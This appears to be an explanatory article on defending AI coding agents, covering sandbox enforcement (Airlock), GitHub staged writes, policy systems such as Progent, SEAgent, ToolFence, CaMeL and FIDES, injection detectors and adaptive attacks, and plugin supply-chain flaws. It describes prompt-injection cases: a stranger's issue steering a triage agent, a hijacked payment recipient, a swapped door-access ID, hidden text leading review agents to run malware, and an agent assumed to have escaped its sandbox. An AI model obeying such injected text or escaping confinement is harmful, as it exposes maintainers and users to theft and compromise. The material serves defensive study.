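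Researchers have found flaws in agent sandboxes that ran part of their enforcement inside the confined environment. ilsoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host* reports two such flaws, both since fixed. In November 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues from Imperial College London and Microsoft published Airlock, a design that moves the enforcement to a separate virtual machine. They assume that the agent has already escaped its ordinary sandbox and taken over the operating system around it.

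Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the computer that hosts them. One contains the agent and its tools. The other, the Airlock machine, stores the rules and the real credentials, and is the agent's only route to files and the network. It also acts as the agent's credential broker: the agent has only a fake key, which the Airlock machine replaces with the real one after checking the request's destination and type against the user's policy.

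An agent that controls its own machine can invent requests, but they still have to pass that check. The Airlock machine similarly checks every file request that reaches it. The processor's firmware (built-in software below the operating system) prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host, which blocks one way of bypassing the Airlock machine.

Airlock also writes information about connections and file access for investigators to an outside ledger, where software can add entries but not change or remove old ones. Each new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger has stored its record. File operations don't wait, so an attacker who took over the Airlock machine could remove the last few seconds of file records, but not earlier ones.

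Abdollahi and colleagues measured the cost by running 12 tasks, six times each, with the OpenClaw agent:

| | Everything in one confidential machine | Airlock | Airlock with the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
| Increase over one machine | – | 7% | 11% |

The increase is small mainly because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Local work, such as running commands and handling requests, took 33% longer with Airlock. The 7% is a rough estimate because the number of steps varied between runs. Disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% faster on average because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The 7% measures the overhead of moving from one confidential machine to two, so it excludes the overhead of confidential computing itself.

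Large transfers between the two machines slowed down much more, running 51 to 70% below the baseline speed. Most file operations lost no more than 14%, but throughput fell by 35% when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing. The paper's summary reports a file-system loss of under 15%, which leaves out this case. The slowdown would probably affect a database that saves every transaction to disk more than an agent that edits source files.

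These measurements come from a prototype, because no commercial processor with the required Arm feature was available. Abdollahi and colleagues used a small development board that imitates the feature in software, and they expect lower overhead on real hardware. They measured speed in their evaluation and based their security claims on an analysis of the design. That analysis assumes that the processor, its firmware and all the software in the Airlock machine work correctly, so a flaw in the software that handles the agent's requests could still let the agent get past Airlock.

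Airlock explicitly excludes misuse of authorised services. If a stranger's issue led the triage agent to post harmful advice, Airlock would let the comment through if the policy allowed posts to GitHub. The ledger would record the connection to GitHub but not the comment's text.

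## Rules that decide whether a call goes through

A sandbox that lets the triage agent reach GitHub also allows every comment the token permits. To block some comments and allow others, software has to check each call's tool, its arguments and sometimes where those arguments came from. Ordinary software applies these rules, with the same result for the same call every time, but the rules have to be written first, and in several recent systems a language model writes them.

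### Staged writes from issue to comment

GitHub's staged writes put several such rules between the agent and the repository. Suppose a stranger opens issue 1347, and the maintainers allow the triage agent one comment and labels from a fixed list. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describe what happens next:

1. A job cleans the issue's text. It disarms @mentions so that they notify nobody, converts HTML tags to plain text, removes links to domains outside the workflow's list, and cuts off very long text.
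2. The agent runs in a job with read-only permissions. To reply, it calls a tool named `add_comment`. The server behind this tool checks the structure of the request and adds it to a file. Nothing appears on GitHub yet.
3. When the agent exits, a detection job opens the file. A second model looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, and returns a pass or a fail.
4. After a pass, another job, which has write permission for issues, checks the kind and number of changes and removes secrets and unwanted links from the text.
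5. The same job sends what remains to GitHub's API, and the comment appears.

Only the detection job depends on a model's judgement:

| Check | What decides | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the incoming text | Fixed patterns | Instructions in ordinary sentences |
| Structure of each request | A fixed schema | Harmful content in a valid form |
| Kind and number of changes | The maintainers' settings | A harmful comment within the limit |
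| Secrets and links in the outgoing text | Fixed patterns | Secrets in an unfamiliar format |
| Threat detection | A model | Anything the model misjudges |

The separation of jobs matters more than any of these checks. GitHub's specification states it as a condition on the workflow file:

permissions(agent job) ∩ {all write permissions} = ∅

Software can check this before the workflow runs, without predicting what the model will do. The writing jobs are also specialised, so a job that creates issues cannot change pull requests.

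Suppose the stranger's issue persuades the agent to open fifty new issues and recommend a harmful package. The new issues fail because the maintainers did not allow that kind of change. But if the recommendation contains no link, it meets every fixed rule, and only the detection model can stop it. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this model uses the same AI engine as the agent by default, so the two may share weaknesses, and it has to read text that the attacker influenced. Fooling the model still gains an attacker little, because its verdict cannot raise the limits or add a kind of change. If the detection job crashes, the workflow stops without writing anything. The fixed rules still apply if maintainers replace the model with their own scanner or turn detection off.

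Because its changes are delayed, the agent cannot see their results during the run. If it creates an issue, for example, it does not get the issue's number, so GitHub lets it use a temporary identifier that the writing job later replaces. The delay suits triage, where the comment is the last step, but works less well when the agent has to open a pull request, wait for the platform's tests and then fix what failed.

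The specification also covers data that agents save for later runs. It assigns each run one of four integrity levels (merged, approved, unapproved or none) and keeps the data from each level in a separate Git branch, so a run that handled a stranger's text cannot save data there for a more trusted run to read. These branches hold the agents' own saved memory, so they would not have protected the package cache that Cline's workflows shared.

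### A policy for the triage agent

Staged writes control what leaves a run. A policy on tool names and arguments applies before each call, so it can also limit what the agent reads and executes. For the triage agent, a small policy might look like this:

```
THIS_ISSUE = the issue that started the run

allow read_issue
allow read_file    if path is inside the repository
allow run_tests    if calls_so_far < 3
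allow add_label    if issue == THIS_ISSUE
                   and label in [bug, docs, question, duplicate]
allow add_comment  if issue == THIS_ISSUE
                   and length(text) <= 2000
                   and calls_so_far < 1
block everything else
```

The platform supplies the value of `THIS_ISSUE`, so injected text cannot change it. Because of the last line, a forgotten rule blocks a useful call instead of allowing an attacker's. `run_tests` takes no arguments because a rule on a general shell command could check only the command's text. The tests still have to run in the sandbox.

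The maintainers need to write this policy only once, whereas a general coding agent would need a new one for every task.

### Letting a model write the policy

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when the tool's arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can try another way to do the task.

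A policy written this early is often too narrow. If a maintainer asks the agent to carry out the steps in a colleague's release checklist, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the checklist. Progent's model therefore proposes changes to the policy as results come in, and an attacker's text may influence those proposals. To limit this, Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

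*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any change that would allow a new call must be approved by a person or permitted by a setting chosen in advance. Otherwise, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB (Agent Security Bench), which covers ten kinds of agent. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. They report that the agent remained useful on both benchmarks. In these tests, though, Progent approved every expansion of the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not contribute to these results, which came from the quality of the policies the model wrote. The initial policy, without updates, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

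Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person would get few requests. However, an attacker would try to trigger those requests.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. This objection still applies with the solver, which can prove that a new policy allows nothing beyond the old one but cannot show that the old one matched the task. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. For the triage agent, false advice in a permitted comment is such an attack.

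### Rules about the path between tools

A policy that checks each call in isolation ignores what the agent read beforehand. The same call to push code may be fine after a maintainer's request but dangerous after the agent reads a stranger's issue. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SEAgent, a framework for mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what programs may do and those programs cannot change it.

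SEAgent gives every tool five labels: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is private. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of the information that passes between users, agents, tools and databases. It then looks for forbidden paths in the graph. In simplified form, one of its rules is:

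```
deny  tool A -> anything -> tool B
if    A returns unfiltered content from outside
and   B writes or executes
and   B has moderate or high sensitivity
```

This rule would stop the triage agent from pushing code after reading an issue. It would also stop the agent from commenting if the maintainers had labelled comments as moderately sensitive. To let it reply, they would have to label comments as low in sensitivity, which exempts comments from the rule. The same rules apply when agents send messages to each other. In one of Ji and colleagues' cases, an untrusted browsing agent asks a trusted agent to unlock a door, and SEAgent blocks the call because the path leading to it began with the untrusted agent.

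With these rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, compared with 39.14% against the undefended agent. No attack succeeded on an extended version of InjecAgent either, where the success rate against the undefended agent ranged from about 7% to 80% depending on the type of attack.

Ji and colleagues measured task performance on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and no attacks. With SEAgent, the share of correct tool calls rose from 70.3% to 74.7% for tasks with one tool, fell from 79.3% to 71.3% for tasks with two, and rose from 63.4% to 67.9% for tasks with three or more. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment.

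These results don't show how much useful work agents could still have done on AgentDojo, where they often have to act on messages and web pages that outsiders wrote. A defence that blocked every such action would also score 0%. Another uncertainty is that SEAgent allows any call that matches none of its rules, so an attack that its rules miss goes through. In Progent, a missing rule stops the agent's work instead.

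### An allowed tool with the attacker's argument

An attacker may be able to do harm through a tool the agent is allowed to use. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. A message from another source tells the agent to use a different account. The agent then calls the payment tool with the correct amount but sends the money to the attacker. The paper calls this within-tool hijacking. A rule that checks only whether the payment tool is allowed would not stop it.

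ToolFence starts with a model that reads only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. The model turns the request into permissions, each with a limit on the number of uses and a rule for every argument:

| Rule for the argument | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The value matches one in the request | An amount of $100 |
| Derived | The value appears in a named field of a named source | The recipient in the bill |
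| Free | None | The wording of a note |

Ordinary software checks each call against these permissions and reserves one use before the call goes ahead. The payment uses up its permission, so a second identical payment fails. When a task needs a permission that the first model did not predict, an isolated model reviews the request and may grant one. The software still checks the call when the agent retries it.

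Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on AgentDojo. The attacks included 85 that changed only an argument of a tool call and 524 that used a different tool. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%.

In tests with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, removing ToolFence's argument checks raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Preventing ToolFence from adding permissions to its initial list hardly changed attack success, but it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. A fixed list of permissions protects the agent but also blocks legitimate steps that nobody predicted.

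Checking an argument's source helps only if the attacker cannot write to that source. In a separate test with 285 unauthorised proposals, ToolFence accepted five, all from a task in which the user's request contained the attacker's account number, labelled as a new landlord's. The triage agent has this problem more often. If a reporter writes that issue 1347 duplicates issue 1203, the number comes from the source the maintainers named but may still be wrong.

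Systems that ask a model to judge every call can handle cases that fixed rules do not anticipate, but they are less predictable. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to audit each call, hides the raw outside content from that model, and reports an attack success rate of 0.65%. When the auditor rejects a call, the agent revises it once and the harness executes the revision without another audit. Progent and ToolFence would check the revised call like any other.

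### A plan made before the agent reads anything

The systems above let the agent read untrusted text and then restrict what it does. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the text away from the model that plans. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern of 2023, in which one model has the tools and another reads the untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system based on CaMeL, describes the original's components. For the triage agent, they would work like this:

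1. The planning model receives only the maintainers' request, for example to label issue 1347. It writes a short program that contains every tool call.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the issue.
3. A quarantined model reads the issue and answers the program's question about it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable with two tags: the sources the value came from, and the people who may read it.
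5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The program might be:

```
issue = read_issue(1347)
kind  = ask_quarantined_model("Which label fits?", issue)
add_label(1347, kind)
```

If the issue contains an instruction to push code, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for pushing and the program has no step that pushes code. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses this design mathematically, an injection cannot make the agent call an extra tool, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan relies on.

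A wrong answer can still do damage. In an example from the same paper, an agent drafts a reply to an email while the quarantined model has access to private notes. An injection leads that model to quote the notes, and the plan sends the reply as intended. Step 5 prevents this because the reply carries the notes' tag and the recipient isn't allowed to read them. An attacker can still learn about the notes from a refused request if its arguments are visible, but the name of the refused tool alone reveals nothing. Maintainers of a public repository should therefore keep arguments out of error messages in logs that strangers can open.

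Ji and colleagues demonstrated another case where the rules produce the wrong result. The owner of a smart home asks an agent to grant door access to their daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. CaMeL makes the right plan, but an injection in the message replaces her ID with the attacker's, and the attacker gets access. A policy could reject every ID that comes from a message, but that would also reject the owner's legitimate request. The owner has asked the agent to trust a source that an attacker can write to, and the tags can only record that the ID came from that source.

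Li and colleagues ran CaMeL alongside ToolFence, which makes theirs an outside test of CaMeL by researchers with a competing system. For Qwen3-max, each cell gives the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, followed by the attack success rate:

| Benchmark | Main type of attack | No defence | ToolFence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in tool results | 66.3% / 21.2% | 64.3% / 0.0% | 43.1% / 0.0% |
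| ASB | Text in tool results and poisoned memory | 71.5% / 40.2% | 67.2% / 4.2% | 45.3% / 10.4% |
| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions | 67.2% / 38.1% | 65.4% / 6.1% | 44.4% / 12.3% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 62.4% / 76.3% | 61.1% / 29.4% | 40.1% / 35.2% |

CaMeL blocked every attack on AgentDojo but completed about a third fewer tasks than the undefended agent. It was also slow. On a subset of 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time per case was 6.31 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, which calls models repeatedly to generate its code. Li and colleagues used the same model for planning and reading, and a stronger planner might do better. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the gap in completed tasks should narrow as models get better at writing code and planning.

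The results in the lower rows are more worrying for anyone who wants a guarantee. A malicious tool description probably affects CaMeL because the planner needs the tool descriptions to write a program. In the AgentLAB attacks, the attacker spreads text over several records so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step. ToolFence's reviewer may then grant an overly broad permission.

### The information-flow rule

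CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that labels data and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) states the rule formally and applies it in FIDES, a Microsoft system.

Each piece of data has a label (*I*, *S*). *I* is its integrity, either T for trusted or U for untrusted, and *S* is the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either part was, and only people who could read both parts may read the result:

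(*I*₁, *S*₁) ⊔ (*I*₂, *S*₂) = (U if *I*₁ or *I*₂ is U, otherwise T; *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂)

A tool call has a label too. If the model chose tool *f* in a context with label ℓ_*f*, and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓ_*n*, the call's label is

ℓ = ℓ_*f* ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ_*n*.

Software then applies two policies before the call:

- **Integrity:** a call with consequences may go ahead only if the integrity part of ℓ is T.
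- **Confidentiality:** an argument that only the people in *S* may read can go to a channel with readers *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

The result of the call gets the label ℓ, combined with the labels of any stored data the tool read, so the labels stay attached to the information through every step the agent takes.

For the triage agent, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
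| The maintainers' instructions | T | Everyone |
| Issue 1347 | U | Everyone |
| The model key | T | Maintainers |
| A context that contains all three | U | Maintainers |

Once the agent has read both the issue and the key, it cannot post a comment, because everyone can read comments but only the maintainers may read text derived from the key. It cannot push code either, because its context is untrusted. The confidentiality policy alone would not stop an injection from steering the agent, but it would keep the key from leaking.

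Applied this strictly, the integrity policy also stops the agent from adding a label, which is its job. To avoid this, when a tool result would make the planning model's context less trusted or restrict who may read it, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. A policy can then require that the choice of tool and recipient be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body of a message. The triage agent, for example, would need a trusted issue number but could post a comment containing untrusted text.

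When the planning model needs information from hidden text, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to fixed options, such as yes or no. FIDES records the answer's type in the label it attaches to the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy may accept it even though it comes from untrusted text. If the triage agent has seven possible labels, a stranger who fully controls the quarantined model can influence log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits, which is enough to cause a wrong label but not to insert a command.

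CaMeL writes its program in advance, whereas FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop and chooses each step after the previous one. The FIDES planner can also read a hidden variable directly, but doing so makes its context untrusted from then on.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, attacks got through, so hiding the text was not enough on its own. When both systems had to obey the policies, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, and with OpenAI's o1 it completed 16% more. This comparison favors FIDES because the policies block much of what the basic agent tries to do. With the policies off, FIDES's added mechanisms reduced useful work by 6.3%. Microsoft ran these tests itself, using models that developers have since replaced.

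### What the guarantees assume

The proofs behind these systems depend on assumptions. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy. That assumption excludes the MCPTox attacks, and it fails whenever a maintainer connects an MCP server whose author they have no reason to trust. The proofs also require that the software tracking the labels is correct and that the agent cannot tamper with it.

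Labels are easy to get wrong. In the Sentry attack, a developer could reasonably have marked error reports as trusted because they came from the company's monitoring service. Every later check would then have worked correctly and still allowed the attack. Labels can also disappear when data leave the system, for example when the triage agent turns a stranger's issue into a comment under the project's account. Ji and colleagues had a language model assign SEAgent's labels and then corrected them by hand. This is practical for a benchmark's 80 tools but becomes laborious when tools change often.

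Developer platforms can easily supply labels because they already record who wrote each issue, comment and commit. GitHub has announced controls for its agentic workflows that would depend on whether a repository is public and on the role of the person who wrote the text. A label based on the author's recorded role would be more reliable than a model's guess, although a trusted maintainer can still paste a stranger's text into a comment.

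Even correct labels do not block every leak. Suppose a program posts "yes" if a private file contains a certain word and "no" if it doesn't. The answer doesn't carry the file's label because its text doesn't come from the file, but anyone who reads it learns something about the file. FIDES enforces what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data the agent passes along directly but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. A stronger property, noninterference, covers such inferences too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a version of noninterference for a small programming language for agents, showing that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that counts as trusted. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for FIDES, because the agent could hardly write anything public after reading anything private.

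### Why open-ended coding is difficult

Costa and colleagues separate tasks by whether the right steps depend on the data. Let *C*(*d*) be the set of call sequences that complete a task when the data are *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂_*d* *C*(*d*) ≠ ∅

The task "Post the latest build log in issue 1347" is data-independent, because the agent fetches the log and posts it whatever the log contains. "Fix the bug in issue 1347" is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the issue to know what is wrong, read the code to find the cause, and run the tests to check its change. Each result determines the next call, and a stranger may have influenced any of these results.

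A CaMeL-style planner would have to write its program before seeing the code. It could leave the difficult parts to the quarantined model, with steps such as "find the faulty file" and "write a corrected version", but then the model exposed to the attacker's text would carry out most of the task. FIDES's restricted answers don't help much either, because a yes or no can choose between two branches of a plan but can't contain a patch, and any answer format long enough for a patch is also long enough for an attack. If the agent reads the code directly instead, its context becomes untrusted, and the integrity policy blocks its next edit if edits count as consequential.

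Progent and ToolFence are more flexible because they can add permissions during a task. In coding, though, the reasons for adding a permission often come from untrusted text. A failed test may mean that the agent needs a new package, but a false error message can give the same impression. A person or a model then has to decide whether the need is real, so the outcome no longer depends only on fixed rules.

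The published tests give little evidence of how often this would happen on a developer platform. None of AgentDojo's four settings involves software development. Ji and colleagues used the travel and mortgage scenarios of a benchmark for groups of agents but left out the software scenario because its agents were connected in too complex a way. They also switched off the policy checks in the two scenarios they kept. A maintainer therefore cannot tell from these results how many bugs a coding agent would still fix under any of the systems.

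A coding agent can avoid part of the problem by treating its whole patch as untrusted. It reads and edits freely inside a sandbox, where edits have no lasting effect, and its changes can leave the sandbox only as a staged pull request. The integrity policy then applies at the merge instead of at every edit. In FIDES's terms, whoever approves the pull request changes the patch's label from U (untrusted) to T (trusted).

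## Scanning prompts, plugins and code

A sandbox can hold a coding agent's patch until someone approves it, but it does not check whether the patch is safe to merge. That requires examining the code, which scanners partly automate. In the triage workflow, scanners could examine the plugins the maintainers install, the issue before the agent reads it, the code the agent writes and the comments it posts.

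| What the scanner examines | Usual method | Output | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming text, such as an issue | A trained classifier | A score for how closely the text resembles an injection | Misses instructions that sound like ordinary work |
| Plugins, skills and MCP servers | Patterns for known malware, static analysis of scripts, a language model for prose | A list of findings | Misses anything that arrives after the scan |
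| The packages a project uses | A lookup in a database of known flaws | The vulnerable versions | Misses flaws that nobody has registered |
| Generated code | Static analysis (examining code without running it) or a language model | The place and kind of each suspected flaw | Flags code that no attacker can reach, and misses flaws that depend on context |
| Outgoing comments and commits | Patterns for credentials | The matching text | Misses a secret in an altered form |

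### Injection detectors and the base rate

The simplest injection detector searches for phrases such as "ignore your instructions", but an attacker can reword them. Most detectors therefore use a classifier, typically a small language model fine-tuned on ordinary prompts and known injections. The classifier scores each text, and the harness blocks any that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, such as bug reports that list commands to run.

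Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a code host scans one million texts, of which 100 are malicious, with a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts:

- Real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 99 ÷ 10,098, or about 1%

In general, if a share *π* of the texts is malicious, the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

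*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless text in 10,000. Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because almost all the alarms come from harmless texts.

The effect of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the number of scans and on what happens after an alarm. A repository that receives 1,000 genuine issues a year would get about ten false alarms, which its maintainers could sort by hand. But a coding agent may scan the result of every tool call. Over 200 independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If every alarm stopped the run, the agent would rarely finish a long task, and developers would probably turn the detector off.

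### When attackers adapt to the detector

The 99% in this calculation applies only if real attacks resemble the ones in the test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

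An adaptive attack works by trial and error. The attacker writes a text, observes how the defence responds, then keeps the most promising versions and changes them again. Nasr and colleagues automated this loop with several methods, including one in which a language model suggests the changes. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

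Their results for defences against injection include:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Markers or a repeated request remind the model of its task | Above 95% for both |
| MetaSecAlign | Training teaches the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector examines the text | Above 90% for each |
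| PIGuard | A separate detector examines the text | 71% |
| MELON | The model runs again with a harmless request, and repeated tool calls suggest an injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

With fixed attacks, the rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The defences stayed the same, so the large differences come from the attacks. The percentages are less useful for ranking the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in a setting close to its original evaluation.

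These results are close to the worst case because the automated attacks had ample computing power and received the detector's score and verdict after each attempt. A stranger who opens an issue on a public repository sees neither the score nor the verdict. But if the detector is publicly available, the attacker can run a copy locally, refine the text until it passes, and then post it.

Many of the successful texts disguised the harmful step as a company rule or a requirement of the task. A detector could flag more of these only by also flagging genuine rules and requirements, and the detectors already produced more false alarms than the other defences in the study. The base-rate problem therefore gets worse when attackers adapt. If they learned to avoid the detector in the example above and it caught only 10 of the 100 attacks, there would still be 9,999 false alarms, and about one alarm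 in 1,000 would be real.

Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. Adaptive attackers did not always succeed in Anthropic's tests of its browser safeguards, but Anthropic also built the attacker used in those tests.

Pillar Security describes a 2026 campaign in which an attacking AI agent replaced a project's agent instructions with its own. Claude Code, which reviewed the project's pull requests, detected and refused the injection within 82 seconds. This was a live attack rather than a benchmark test, but one refusal is little evidence of how Claude Code would fare against an attacker who revised the text after each failure.

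In July, two researchers at the AI Now Institute tailored an attack to AI tools that review code for security problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, they hid text in a code library that led Claude Code and Codex to run a malicious program while reviewing it. This was a proof of concept with no reported success rate, but it is a good reason to run any scanner based on a language model without a shell or credentials.

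### Plugins and skills before installation

Maintainers can extend an agent with skills, which are bundles of written instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. A plugin may combine several skills with other scripts and the settings for an MCP server. A scanner can compare these files with known malware, trace what the scripts do, and use a language model to look for harmful instructions in the prose.

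*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites two surveys of public skills with very different results. The security company Snyk found at least one critical issue in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Much of the gap must come from what the surveys measured, since a critical issue can be accidental, such as a password that a careless author left in a skill. The surveys also used different samples, and the second could count only the attacks it confirmed.

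The second survey gives a realistic base rate of malicious skills. At that rate, if a scanner caught 99% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, roughly one alarm in seven would be real. That is much better than one in 100, and a marketplace reviews each skill once instead of each time an agent reads it, so a person can reasonably check every alarm.

Pattern matching works well here because attackers reuse their work. One attacker accounted for more than half of the 157 confirmed cases, using templates that imitated known brands. Once someone identifies one of these skills, a marketplace can easily search for near copies. Harmful instructions in ordinary prose are harder to detect, and Trent notes that traditional scanners often miss them.

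A plugin can rely on content outside its own files. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin can connect the agent to a remote MCP server, whose operator can change the server's responses without a commit, a review or an automated test. A scan of the plugin can find the server's address but cannot determine what the server will return later.

### Code that arrives after the scan

0DIN, Mozilla's programme for AI security research, demonstrated a similar gap for ordinary repositories on 25 June 2026. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), a developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent follows the setup notes, hits an error, and runs the command suggested in the error message. That command starts a setup script, which fetches a short text from the internet's name system (DNS) and runs it as a command. In the demonstration,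 the text gave the attacker a shell with all the developer's access.

The harmful command was never in the repository, so scanning the files could not have found it. The attacker could also change it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history. But the script that fetched a text and ran it was in the repository, and a static-analysis rule could flag scripts that do both. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far in concluding that no scanner would ever catch the attack. Such a rule would cause false alarms, because some legitimate installers also download and run code, but the developer would at least learn that the project's files did not contain everything that would run.

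Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show developers what a setup command will run, including the contents of its scripts and anything they fetch. This would help with short scripts, but a long installer may fetch hundreds of files, which few developers would read. Even if nobody recognised the command as malicious, a sandbox with an egress allowlist could have stopped the attacker from connecting to the machine, although the command could still have damaged files the sandbox let it change.

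0DIN sells a scanner for AI systems, and its demonstration involved no real victim. But Trent describes a real campaign, known as ClawHavoc, that worked in a similar way. The attackers placed large numbers of malicious skills on a marketplace, with instructions for agents to fetch and run a program that stole passwords and keys.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

Marketplaces try to prevent later changes by pinning each plugin to the version they reviewed. Git identifies every commit by a hash, a 40-character string that stands for one exact snapshot of the code. The marketplace records the hash of the snapshot it reviewed, and the agent is supposed to install only that snapshot.

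AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check that the plugin code they received from Git matched the pinned commit they had requested. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git resolves names to supply different code. The agent would install it and still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

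A better scan of the plugin would not have helped, because the code that the marketplace scanned was harmless. Instead, the agent should check the hash of the code in its folder after the download and stop if it differs from the pinned hash. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the attack could also reach people who had installed a plugin months earlier. It would begin when the marketplace recorded a new hash for the plugin, and the user would not have to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) gives the vendors' responses:

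| Agent | Response when AIR published the flaw |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix, because Google has retired the product |

GitHub replied that its platform rejects branch names that imitate a hash, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. This prevents the attack on Copilot when the plugin's repository is on GitHub. AIR answered that Copilot can also install plugins from other hosts, some of which allow such names. Gemini CLI's version of the flaw works differently, so blocking these names does not protect it.

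AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it says its customers were not affected. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its technical findings. AIR demonstrated the flaw with its own test exploits, so its report does not show how often criminals have used the flaw.

Even when an agent verifies a plugin's own code, the packages the plugin depends on may change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server in a lab at the security company Corelight. The administrator had fixed the server's version, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of packages. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including the cryptography library. The program that started the server ignored the project's list of exact package hashes and chose package versions again whenever it rebuilt the installation. A scan on the first day would have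 covered only one of the 15 sets.

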